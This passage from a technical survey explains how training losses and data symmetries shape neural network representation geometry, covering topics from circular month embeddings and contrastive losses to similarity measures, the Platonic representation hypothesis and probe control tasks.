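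The ripples are waves of increasing frequency, which a linear probe can combine into a straight line. The probe can therefore decode the year accurately from a curve that winds through many dimensions, so its accuracy is no evidence that the years lie along a line.

In another test, Karkada and colleagues imitated a text in which no sentence names two months. They set the 144 month-month entries of $M$ to zero, the value for words that occur together as often as chance predicts. In the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce those zeros, but with 1,000 dimensions, the months again formed a circle in the correct order.

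Other words that vary with the season explain this. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August than with December. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of such words, while the change to the months' own entries stays the same size, so when there are many such words, the main eigenvectors barely move. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the numbers "one" to "seventeen" were not. A model could therefore represent the months in a circle even if its training text never listed them in order.

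### Chords and other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to any finite group of symmetries, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. If no symmetry in the group changes the co-occurrence matrix, the coordinates of the embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that combine the way the symmetries do. For shifts of the calendar, the coordinates are again sines and cosines.

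They first repeated the month test on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Averaging over all pairs of months the same interval apart explained 87% of the variation in month co-occurrence. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels.

Chords in Bach's 371 chorales are a new case. Moving every chord up by the same number of semitones, or turning the chords upside down so that major becomes minor, roughly preserves how often they occur together. These symmetries predict that the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same size in the same plane. In one allowed solution, each semitone is a turn of 150°, so chords seven semitones apart are neighbours, as in the circle of fifths from music theory. That solution matched the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98. The symmetries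 allow several circles, and as with the months, which is largest depends on the data.

The evidence from a trained network is more limited. In ChordBERT, a model of chord sequences, the average cosine was 0.91, but Storan and colleagues derived the prediction from the model's own activations instead of the chord counts, and they chose a layer where the symmetric structure was strong. The result shows that the activations have the symmetry, but not that the chord counts produced it. In five of the seven language models they examined, they also report patterns for stars and planets that match the natural waves on a sphere.

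### Alignment and uniformity

With InfoNCE, part of the geometry follows from the loss without any data statistics. Wang and Isola showed in 2020 that the loss splits into two terms as the number of negatives grows. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Gaussianization*, restate the result as follows. Let $U$ and $V$ be the unit-length representations of a positive pair, and $W$ the representation of an independent input. After subtracting the logarithm of the number of negatives, the loss tends to

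$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}[U^\top V]+\mathbb{E}_U\log\mathbb{E}_W\,e^{U^\top W/\tau}.$$

The left term is lowest when both members of every pair have the same representation (alignment). With perfect alignment, the total is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere (uniformity).

An encoder can have both properties only if the augmentations split the inputs into very many separate groups, because perfect alignment maps every input in a class linked by shared augmentations to the same point. As the shuffled encoders showed, the loss then determines the shape of the cloud of representations, but not where each photograph goes within it.

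If unit vectors are spread uniformly over the sphere in $d$ dimensions, their projection onto any direction has variance $1/d$ and is nearly Gaussian when $d$ is large. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Betser and colleagues that low-dimensional projections of InfoNCE representations become Gaussian as the dimension grows, provided the positive pairs align and the lengths of the vectors concentrate around one value. A bell-shaped histogram along some direction may therefore reflect the loss and the number of dimensions rather than the concept that direction is supposed to encode.

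### What a Gaussian test can miss

Some methods aim for a similar cloud of representations without using negatives. Balestriero and LeCun's LeJEPA (2025) has two loss terms. One pulls the representations of the two copies of an input together. The other, SIGReg, projects the representations onto random directions and penalises departures from a bell curve. Zhao and colleagues prove that an idealised version of LeJEPA has the same target as InfoNCE once the vectors are scaled to unit length.

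SIGReg can't guarantee alignment by itself. If the two copies of each photograph received independent Gaussian vectors, both sets of vectors would pass the test even though each photograph's two vectors were unrelated. Weaker tests don't guarantee uniformity. VICReg, an older method, controls only variances and correlations, so a cloud of just four points can satisfy it perfectly. In two dimensions, for example, putting a quarter of the photographs at each of $(\pm\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\pm\sqrt2)$ gives both coordinates a variance of 1 and no correlation.

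Zhao and colleagues combine the two checks by testing the average of the two copies. The average of two unit vectors is shorter when they disagree, so one Gaussian test can detect both misalignment and unevenness. Its loss $\mathcal J$ is zero exactly at the ideal InfoNCE solution, and it also limits how far InfoNCE is from its minimum:

$$\text{excess InfoNCE}\;\le\;\frac{9.12}{\tau}\sqrt{\mathcal J}+\log(1+c\,\mathcal J).$$

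In eight dimensions with $\tau=0.2$, the constant $c$ is about 49,000, so even $\mathcal J=0.0001$ allows an excess of 2.2 nats. An encoder that maps every input to the same vector has an excess of 3.6 nats.

The two losses can also favour different representations away from the minimum. If the content shared by two copies is spread unevenly, adding content specific to one copy ("style"), such as the colour of a particular crop, makes the overall cloud more even. This lowers $\mathcal J$, whereas InfoNCE penalises it when the cloud is already nearly uniform. In simulations, Zhao and colleagues found that encoders trained on $\mathcal J$ alone kept style, and a strong enough alignment term removed it. For LeJEPA, the largest safe weight on SIGReg falls as the batch grows, so a setting that removes style in small batches may keep it in large ones. InfoNCE training also reached a lower value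 of one of the new losses than training on that loss from scratch, so the training algorithm didn't get as close as it could have to the target the theorem describes.

### Waves in photographs

Photographs have a symmetry like that of the months, in that the correlation between two pixels across a large and varied collection depends on their displacement and hardly at all on their position in the picture. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, use this symmetry to work out what a small network should learn. Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Shifting the image cyclically, so that whatever leaves one edge returns at the other, doesn't change the power of any wave, so a representation made of these powers is perfectly aligned under such shifts. Dividing each power by its average over the collection gives every coordinate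 the same variance, as uniformity requires.

For a few simple augmentations, this representation minimises a loss that equals InfoNCE, up to a constant, if the representations are Gaussian and the batch is infinitely large. The result holds for photographs, fractals and plain noise. But any selection of frequencies that survive the augmentations minimises the loss equally well, so an optimal representation may be useless for recognising objects. Adding noise to the augmentations makes some frequencies better than others, because the noise obscures weak waves, while strong ones need less amplification to reach equal variance. In most of the image collections tested, this favours the middle frequencies.

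Torralba and Weiss trained networks with one convolutional layer on nine collections of real and artificial images. With simple augmentations, the filters became waves, as predicted. With the augmentations used in leading methods, which vary each crop's size and shape and distort colours more heavily, the filters responded to small patches instead, so the prediction fails in the setting closest to practice. Even where the prediction held, most of the improvement in recognition came from equalising the variances, and a simple calculation on the raw pixels gave comparable accuracy with most augmentations. The loss has many minima, so which one a network reaches also depends on gradient descent.

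### The modality gap

CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, has one encoder for images and another for captions, both trained with InfoNCE to match each image to its caption. At the ideal minimum, an image and its caption would have the same vector. In trained models, the image vectors occupy one region of the sphere and the caption vectors another, a separation called the modality gap. One explanation is that the two encoders' outputs start in different regions and training never brings them together.

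Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested whether a modality gap requires different starting points. They gave two encoders identical initial weights and trained both on pictures of handwritten digits, so there was no gap at the start and no difference in the kind of data. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' representations moved apart almost immediately, and their centres ended up 0.75 apart. A linear probe always identified which encoder had produced a vector. At temperatures of 0.09 or more, the distance was about 0.07, and at high temperatures the probe did no better than chance.

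Their explanation starts from encoders that can't rank every match first. For example, two images might each have one correct and one wrong caption, with the correct caption ahead by 0.1 in cosine similarity for the first image and behind by 0.1 for the second. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss on the second image is 10 nats and the average loss is 5. Shrinking both differences to 0.01 lowers the average to 0.81 without changing either ranking. Low temperatures therefore favour a narrow range of similarities when the encoders make mistakes.

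This explains the narrow range better than it explains the gap. If all images and captions had the same vector, the range of similarities would be just as narrow and there would be no gap. The experiment shows that separate encoders trained at a low temperature move apart, but the argument doesn't explain why they do this rather than narrow the range in some other way.

Closing the gap can help or hurt. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs in several ways. One of these, called xNCE, swaps some images and captions so that a few negatives come from the same modality. The second column of the table gives the distance between the centres of the two modalities, the third gives the average precision of a linear probe for the objects in an image, and the last gives accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by comparing them with class names.

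| Training | Distance | Object probe | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, temperature near 0.01 | 0.88 | 18.2% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 70.5% | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 17.9% | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 28.9% | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Raising the temperature closed the gap and made objects much easier to decode, but it ruined classification by class name. A little swapping removed most of the gap and slightly improved classification. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model is.

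### How concept directions line up

Many methods for reading or steering networks assume that a concept has the same direction in every context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how such directions develop during training. In their example, the inputs are red or blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives the shape direction for red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives the shape direction for blue objects. The alignment $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

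Let $s=\pm1$ stand for shape and $c=\pm1$ for colour, and write the average representation of each group as $m+sa+cb+sc\,e$. The shape direction is $2(a+e)$ for red and $2(a-e)$ for blue. If $a$ and $e$ are at right angles,

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The vector $e$ describes how the effect of shape depends on colour, so alignment is perfect only when this interaction vanishes.

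The exact solution is for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. It assumes symmetric data, a squared-error loss with a penalty on large weights in the head, and a head that is always optimal for the current encoder. The strength $\lambda$ of each component then changes as

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,xy}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the component's strengths in the inputs and the targets, and $1/\gamma$ is the size of the penalty. While $\lambda$ is small, growth is exponential at a rate proportional to $xy$. If shape has a larger $xy$ than the interaction, it pulls far ahead and $\alpha$ can come close to 1. Once $\lambda$ is large, it grows only as $\sqrt{xy\,t}$. The interaction catches up, and $\alpha$ falls to

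$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the values of $\nu$ for the inputs and the targets. For $\nu_x=0.25$ and $\nu_y=0.16$, the final alignment is 0.67. If the targets label shape and colour separately, $\nu_y=0$ and alignment becomes perfect, as in earlier theories. Next-token targets may well contain interactions, so there is less reason to expect perfect alignment from language models.

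In this model, the data and targets determine the final alignment, while the size of the initial weights determines its peak. With very small initial weights, alignment stays near 1 for so long that an experimenter could mistake it for the final value. Adding layers raises the final alignment if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. In the same example, six hidden layers raise it to 0.71, and no number of layers can raise it above 0.72, the alignment of the targets. The final alignment also depends on the nonlinearity. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, even perfectly aligned targets don't guarantee perfect alignment.

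In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, alignment rose and fell before levelling off well below 1. Results from small ResNets trained on a similar task also matched the theory. Across 20 random seeds, larger initial weights lowered the peak and more layers raised the final alignment. These tests confirm the direction of the effects but not the formula for the final value.

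The theory also predicts that common nonlinearities weaken alignment. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, using 18 concepts such as the change from an English word to its Spanish translation. They replaced the nonlinearity in the block just before the measured activations with the identity function, and alignment rose for all 18 concepts. Linear probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. The intervention changed the network after training, so it doesn't test the predictions about how alignment develops.

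### A disputed claim about prediction

*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, claims that the best predictor of a system and its environment will often represent the environment. The intuition is reasonable, since a slow, quiet environment is easier to predict than a fast, noisy system. The main theorem is about a linear encoder that outputs one number $y$ and has to predict the next value of $y$ from the current one.

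Liu's example doesn't support the claim it is meant to prove. The loss is the squared error in the units of $y$, so an encoder can lower it by choosing a direction with little variance. The encoder that reads only the system has an error of 0.174 and predicts about 92% of the variance of its output. The supposedly better encoder has an error of 0.074 but predicts only about 0.2% of the variance of its output. It also puts slightly more weight on the system (0.72) than on the environment (0.69), whereas the theorem requires the opposite.

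Liu's experiment with small recurrent networks is more relevant. Networks trained to predict both an oscillator and its hidden environment represented mainly the environment in 55% of runs, compared with 24% when the loss covered only the oscillator. When the environment changed, the typical error rose by 82% for networks trained on both and stayed the same for those trained on the oscillator alone. This supports the narrower conclusion that the targets of a predictive loss can affect both what a network represents and how well it predicts when conditions change.

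## Measuring and comparing the geometry of trained networks

Researchers use a score to compare how two networks arrange their inputs. A circle of months is easy to recognise on a plot, but a plot can't show whether two arrangements in thousands of dimensions are alike. The score depends on the choice of layer, inputs, similarity measure and baseline.

### Layer, inputs and measure

The choice of layer matters because a network changes how its inputs are arranged relative to one another from layer to layer. A transformer also produces one vector per token at every layer, so researchers must choose how to get one vector per input. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) averaged each caption's token vectors for language models and used the vector of a special summary token for image models.

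Both networks must process the same inputs, or matched ones such as photographs and their captions. With more inputs, the score tests finer distinctions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, looked up the nearest neighbours of Wikipedia images in the representations of DINOv2. The average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour was 0.80 among 1,024 images and 0.91 among a million. In the small set, the closest match to a particular car may simply be another vehicle.

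For the measure, put the representations of $n$ inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ for one network and $Y$ for the other, and subtract the average row from each. The representational similarity matrix (RSM) of the first network is $XX^\top$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries of two such matrices, or the corresponding distances. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between the two RSMs, treated as long lists of numbers:

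$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average of these correlations. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection:

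$$\min_{W^\top W=I}\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F.$$

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Other invertible linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | no effect | changes it | change it |
| CKA | no effect | no effect | change it |
| CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Procrustes distance | no effect | changes it | change it |

Nielsen and colleagues give a rule for choosing among them: a measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave the model's output distribution the same. For the last layer of a language model, those are the invertible linear maps, so CCA fits and CKA doesn't. Take a representation with 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and stretch one of them tenfold. Every canonical correlation is still 1, but

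$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{99+10^2}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{99+10^4}}\approx0.20.$$

The spectral contrastive loss fixes the inner products between an encoder's representations, so CKA or Procrustes distance is the better match for encoders trained with it. Matching the measure to the loss in this way is appropriate for claims about what the loss determines. An engineer who wants to know whether two encoders retrieve the same photographs needs a measure that is sensitive to stretching, because stretching can change which photograph is nearest.

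### Large features dominate the score

CKA also gives more weight to properties that produce large differences in activation. Suppose a network represents two unrelated yes-or-no properties, one by a coordinate that is $+3$ or $-3$ and the other by a coordinate that is $+1$ or $-1$. A linear probe can read both perfectly. If a second network has the same large coordinate but an unrelated small one, the CKA is $81/82\approx0.99$. If it has the same small coordinate but an unrelated large one, the CKA is $1/82\approx0.01$. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

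In 2024, Lampinen and co-authors reported that networks trained to compute several properties equally well still represented the simpler ones more strongly. A high CKA between two such networks may therefore be weak evidence that they represent the harder properties similarly, even if their outputs depend on those properties just as much. Koepke and colleagues found a similar concentration when they compared image models with language models, with three directions accounting for 80% of the CKA.

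### Scores for unrelated networks

A similarity score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would score. For two matrices of independent normal random numbers with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but Gröger and colleagues show that it still rises with width. The problem is worse for CCA, because every canonical correlation is generally 1, even for random numbers, once there are at least as many dimensions as inputs.

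Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 24-layer networks give 576 pairs of layers to choose from, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose works for any measure. Shuffle the captions among the photographs, using the same shuffle for every layer, and compute the highest score again. Repeat this a few hundred times and let $\tau$ be the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

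$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with $\tau=0.50$ becomes 0.20. Shuffling shows only that the networks have more in common than expected by chance. To judge whether their agreement is high, researchers also need a pair of networks that should agree, such as two networks whose training runs differ only in random seed.

### An elephant in the hidden layer

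Braun, Grant and Saxe, in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much the RSM can vary when the function stays the same. Their network has two layers and no nonlinearity. It turns an input $x$ into a hidden vector $h=W_1x$ and an output $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1),$$

so inserting $Q$ and its inverse between the layers leaves every output unchanged. The similarity of two inputs, however, goes from $h_i^\top h_j$ to $h_i^\top Q^\top Q\,h_j$.

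Take a network that has to reproduce the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. It can do so with $W_1=W_2=I$, which keeps the hidden vectors at right angles, or with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $W_1$ is the map that earlier narrowed a right angle between two contexts to about 18°. Spare hidden neurons leave even more room. Braun and colleagues used this freedom on a network that assigns items to places in a hierarchy. They chose weights for which the items' hidden points form the outline of an elephant, and the network still solves the task perfectly.

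Requiring small weights removes this freedom. In the example, the squared weights add up to 22 for the second network and 4 for the first. Four is the minimum, and the only networks that reach it are rotations and reflections of the first, which all have the same RSM. In general, the RSM is unique for a given function if the network has the smallest possible sum of squared weights, or the smallest sum of squared hidden activations and output weights. Two networks that compute the same function can still have different RSMs if one meets the first condition and the other meets the second. Making the overall map $W_2W_1$ as small as possible isn't enough, because $Q$ cancels out of it.

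The same cancellation explains which pressures on a network could favour a particular representation. Noise in the inputs reaches the output only through $W_2W_1$, and error on new data also depends only on that product, so neither can favour one $Q$ over another. Noise in the weights can. The hidden activations multiply any noise in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any noise in $W_1$. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is, up to a constant,

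$$\frac1{2P}\Big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\Big),$$

where the columns of $X$ are now the $P$ inputs. Networks that minimise this have an RSM that depends only on the training data. A representation that reflects the structure of the task is therefore a sign of robustness to changes in the weights, or of a training method that keeps weights small, but not of good generalisation.

Braun and colleagues also randomly varied the weights of linear networks while keeping their outputs identical. Where the RSM was free to vary, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, and a linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the network's function had changed.

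The nonlinear simulations used a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits. One simulation rearranged the network's hidden activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted class of every training image. Since outputs can change even when predicted classes don't, other simulations used changes that keep the outputs exactly the same, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons that the next layer ignores. Over eight starting points, these changes did not affect test error but made the networks degrade faster under weight noise. Duplicating neurons did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. Input noise hurt only the networks with altered weights for pixels that never vary in the training data. These results match the linear theory but cover only a few kinds of change to one small architecture.

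### Two networks, one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that each generate an image of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single picture shows its entire behaviour. A hidden neuron's activations over all positions also form a picture, which shows how the neuron responds to every input without any sampling.

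Two networks produce skull images that look identical. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking favourites from mutated variants, with no target in mind. Researchers trained the other by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to copy the first network's output, using the same architecture but starting from random weights. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the SGD-trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

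Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed an eye while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the skull and broke its symmetry. They selected the examples they published but also released the full set. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity in several disconnected places, and entangled because the network mixes features that should be independent. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

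To address the objection that the trained network might look orderly in other coordinates, Kumar and colleagues plotted the principal directions of the activations and changed weights along random directions. The disorder remained. The weight changes break the skull's symmetry, which is stronger evidence of disorder than sensitivity to the changes alone, since rescaling neurons can increase that sensitivity without altering the output.

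The cause is harder to establish because the two networks differ in several ways at once. The bred network grew from a simpler one, people selected its ancestors, and symmetry appeared among those ancestors long before the skull did. Earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, which the paper cites, used the same evolutionary algorithm with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets and produced more bloated networks. This suggests that the fixed target, and not only SGD, is a cause.

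The hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, but the paper leaves open whether large models have them. Its evidence about large models is behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, though Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned a single procedure for adding or merely covered more cases. Follow-up work has concentrated on changing training. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra loss meant to encourage the regular activation patterns of Picbreeder networks, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links organised representations to retaining old skills while learning new ones.

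### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Separately trained networks resemble each other surprisingly often, given that training can produce such different internals. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, even images and text, converge towards a shared representation of reality as they grow. Their main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours of the image in an image model and of the caption in a language model, and counted how many the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models.

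The overlap was modest when Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, an open language model. The lists shared an average of 1.35 of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

Gröger and colleagues used their shuffling method to recalibrate similarity scores for 204 pairs of image and language models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell similarly, from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between inputs.

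Koepke and colleagues dispute even that, using a larger set of possible neighbours. With 15 million images and captions, the overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 1.35 to 0.08. A larger set makes it harder for any two models to agree on ten neighbours, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept much of their overlap. Cross-modal agreement held steady only when the neighbourhood stayed at 1% of the set. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test measured agreement on broad categories. Within the category of cars, for instance, a caption may identify the car's model while an image encoder groups cars by pose.

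Missing detail in the captions explains part of the gap. On ImageNet photographs, longer captions raised the agreement, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words. With the long captions, agreement between image and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between image models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. Koepke and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models share coarse structure but differ in fine structure. Their other figures fit this interpretation less well, because the share was 77–85% for the arrangement of photographs within a class, about the same as the 84% for the arrangement of class averages.

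Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer align better with DINOv2 as their scores on reasoning benchmarks rise, although the trend partly continued on two tests closer to next-word prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both papers find that models align much less across modalities than within the same modality.

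*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives one set of conditions under which convergence would be exact for joint-embedding predictive architectures, the family to which LeJEPA belongs. According to its theorem, if two modalities depict the same world, and the positive pairs in each relate the same states of that world, separately trained models reach the same representation up to a rotation. The condition on the pairs is demanding, because random crops of a photograph and neighbouring passages of a text don't obviously relate the same states. The paper also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did, so increasing scale isn't the only way to improve alignment.

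A claim of convergence is incomplete without a statement of what converges. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats each comparison as a test of one relation among the inputs, such as which inputs are neighbours, with a stated tolerance. The set of tests that two models pass then describes what they share. On the evidence so far, image and language models pass tests of broad categories but fail tests of fine-grained neighbourhoods.

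### One language, different training mixtures

Language models can also differ when the inputs and architecture are the same. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 language models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They asked whether the second language changes how a model arranges English concepts.

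For each pair of models, they used 3,000 common English words to find the best rotation at each layer. They then tested these rotations on 1,000 other concepts, measuring where each concept lay along 50 contrasts such as red versus white. "Wedding dress", for example, might lie closer to red in one model than in another. The test needs separate concepts because a rotation can fit the words used to find it and still misplace others. As a baseline, they subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed in their random seed.

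The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than the baseline in all 32 comparisons. This held when both models had seen the same amount of English, when both had trained for the same number of steps, and when they had no English documents in common. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. Aligning the models with an affine map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate, did not remove the difference. Next-token outputs leave such a map undetermined, so a difference that appeared only when the models were aligned by rotation would have been easier to dismiss.

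The size and location of the effect depend on the measure. The excess disagreement in position along the contrasts averaged 0.386 inside the network, nearly 28 times the 0.014 in the token embeddings. That measure grows with the length of the vectors, but the peak in the middle layers remained after Mukherjee and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length. The excess was only three times as large inside the network when measured by cosine similarity between concepts (0.042 against 0.014), and it was smaller there when measured by nearest neighbours (0.015 against 0.029).

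Each bilingual condition had only one random seed, and the baseline at each stage of training comes from three pairs of models, so the results for individual languages are uncertain. The study also didn't measure what the models write, so it doesn't show whether a shift of "wedding dress" along the red–white contrast affects a sentence about weddings.

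## Testing transfer and behaviour on changed data

The direct way to find out whether a network can do a particular job is to test it on that job, since a score that compares the geometry of two networks doesn't show whether either can do it. An engineer may want to know whether a representation is useful for a task that wasn't part of training, or whether a network still works when a correlation that held throughout its training data breaks. Standard tests exist for both, but it is easy to read too much into their results.

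### Three ways to attach a new task

An engineer with a trained encoder and labelled examples of a new task can test transfer in three ways. A linear probe, described in earlier sections, freezes the encoder and fits a linear head to many examples. A few-shot probe also freezes the encoder but uses only a handful of examples per class. Full fine-tuning attaches a new head and trains it together with the encoder. People report all three results as transfer accuracy, but the results support different claims.

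A linear probe that does well on new data shows that the label is linearly decodable. With enough examples, the probe's accuracy depends little on how the label is mixed with everything else in the representation.

With few examples it matters a great deal. Suppose the averages of two classes lie at a distance $m$ on either side of the origin, and every one of the $d$ coordinates has independent noise of variance 1. A simple few-shot head averages $k$ examples from each class and projects new inputs onto the difference between the two averages. Its accuracy is about

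$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{m^2+d/(2k)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $m=2$ and unlimited examples, the accuracy is 97.7% in any number of dimensions. With five examples per class, it is 95% in 20 dimensions and 61% in 2,000. The label is equally decodable in both cases, but in 2,000 dimensions irrelevant variation swamps it. A poor few-shot result is therefore bad news for someone with ten labels, but it isn't evidence that the information is missing.

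Full fine-tuning tests the pretrained weights as a starting point for further training. It can succeed even if the frozen representation was useless, because the network can learn the task from the new labels. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to predict the next state of simulated supernova explosions, which none of them did well. The task was to estimate the total internal energy of the gas under conditions outside the training range. A linear probe on frozen activations was wrong by 140% on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, with an uncertainty just as large, and raised the correlation with the true energy from about 0.2 to 0.71.

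Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hid a failed model. An engineer who only needs the energy might call the same result a success. Measuring how much pretraining contributed would require training the same architecture from random weights on the same labels and comparing the results.

### Controls for a probe

A probe also learns, so its accuracy may reflect what it memorised rather than how the encoder organised its input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that uses random labels. Their probes assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a sentence, using the representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "horse" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict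 these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe, it is $97.2-71.2=26.0$ points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

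The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random tags, so the extra capacity mostly helps it memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons restored much of the selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and neurons during training, was the usual way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

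Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to this control. It tested a probe that works by prompting a language model, and the probe reached 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels. Each word always gets the same random tag, so a representation that identifies the word already contains what a probe needs to look up the tag. Selectivity is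 therefore safer for comparing probes on one representation than as an absolute measure. Low selectivity also doesn't show that the property is absent. Barez and colleagues take it to mean that nobody can tell what the probe relied on.

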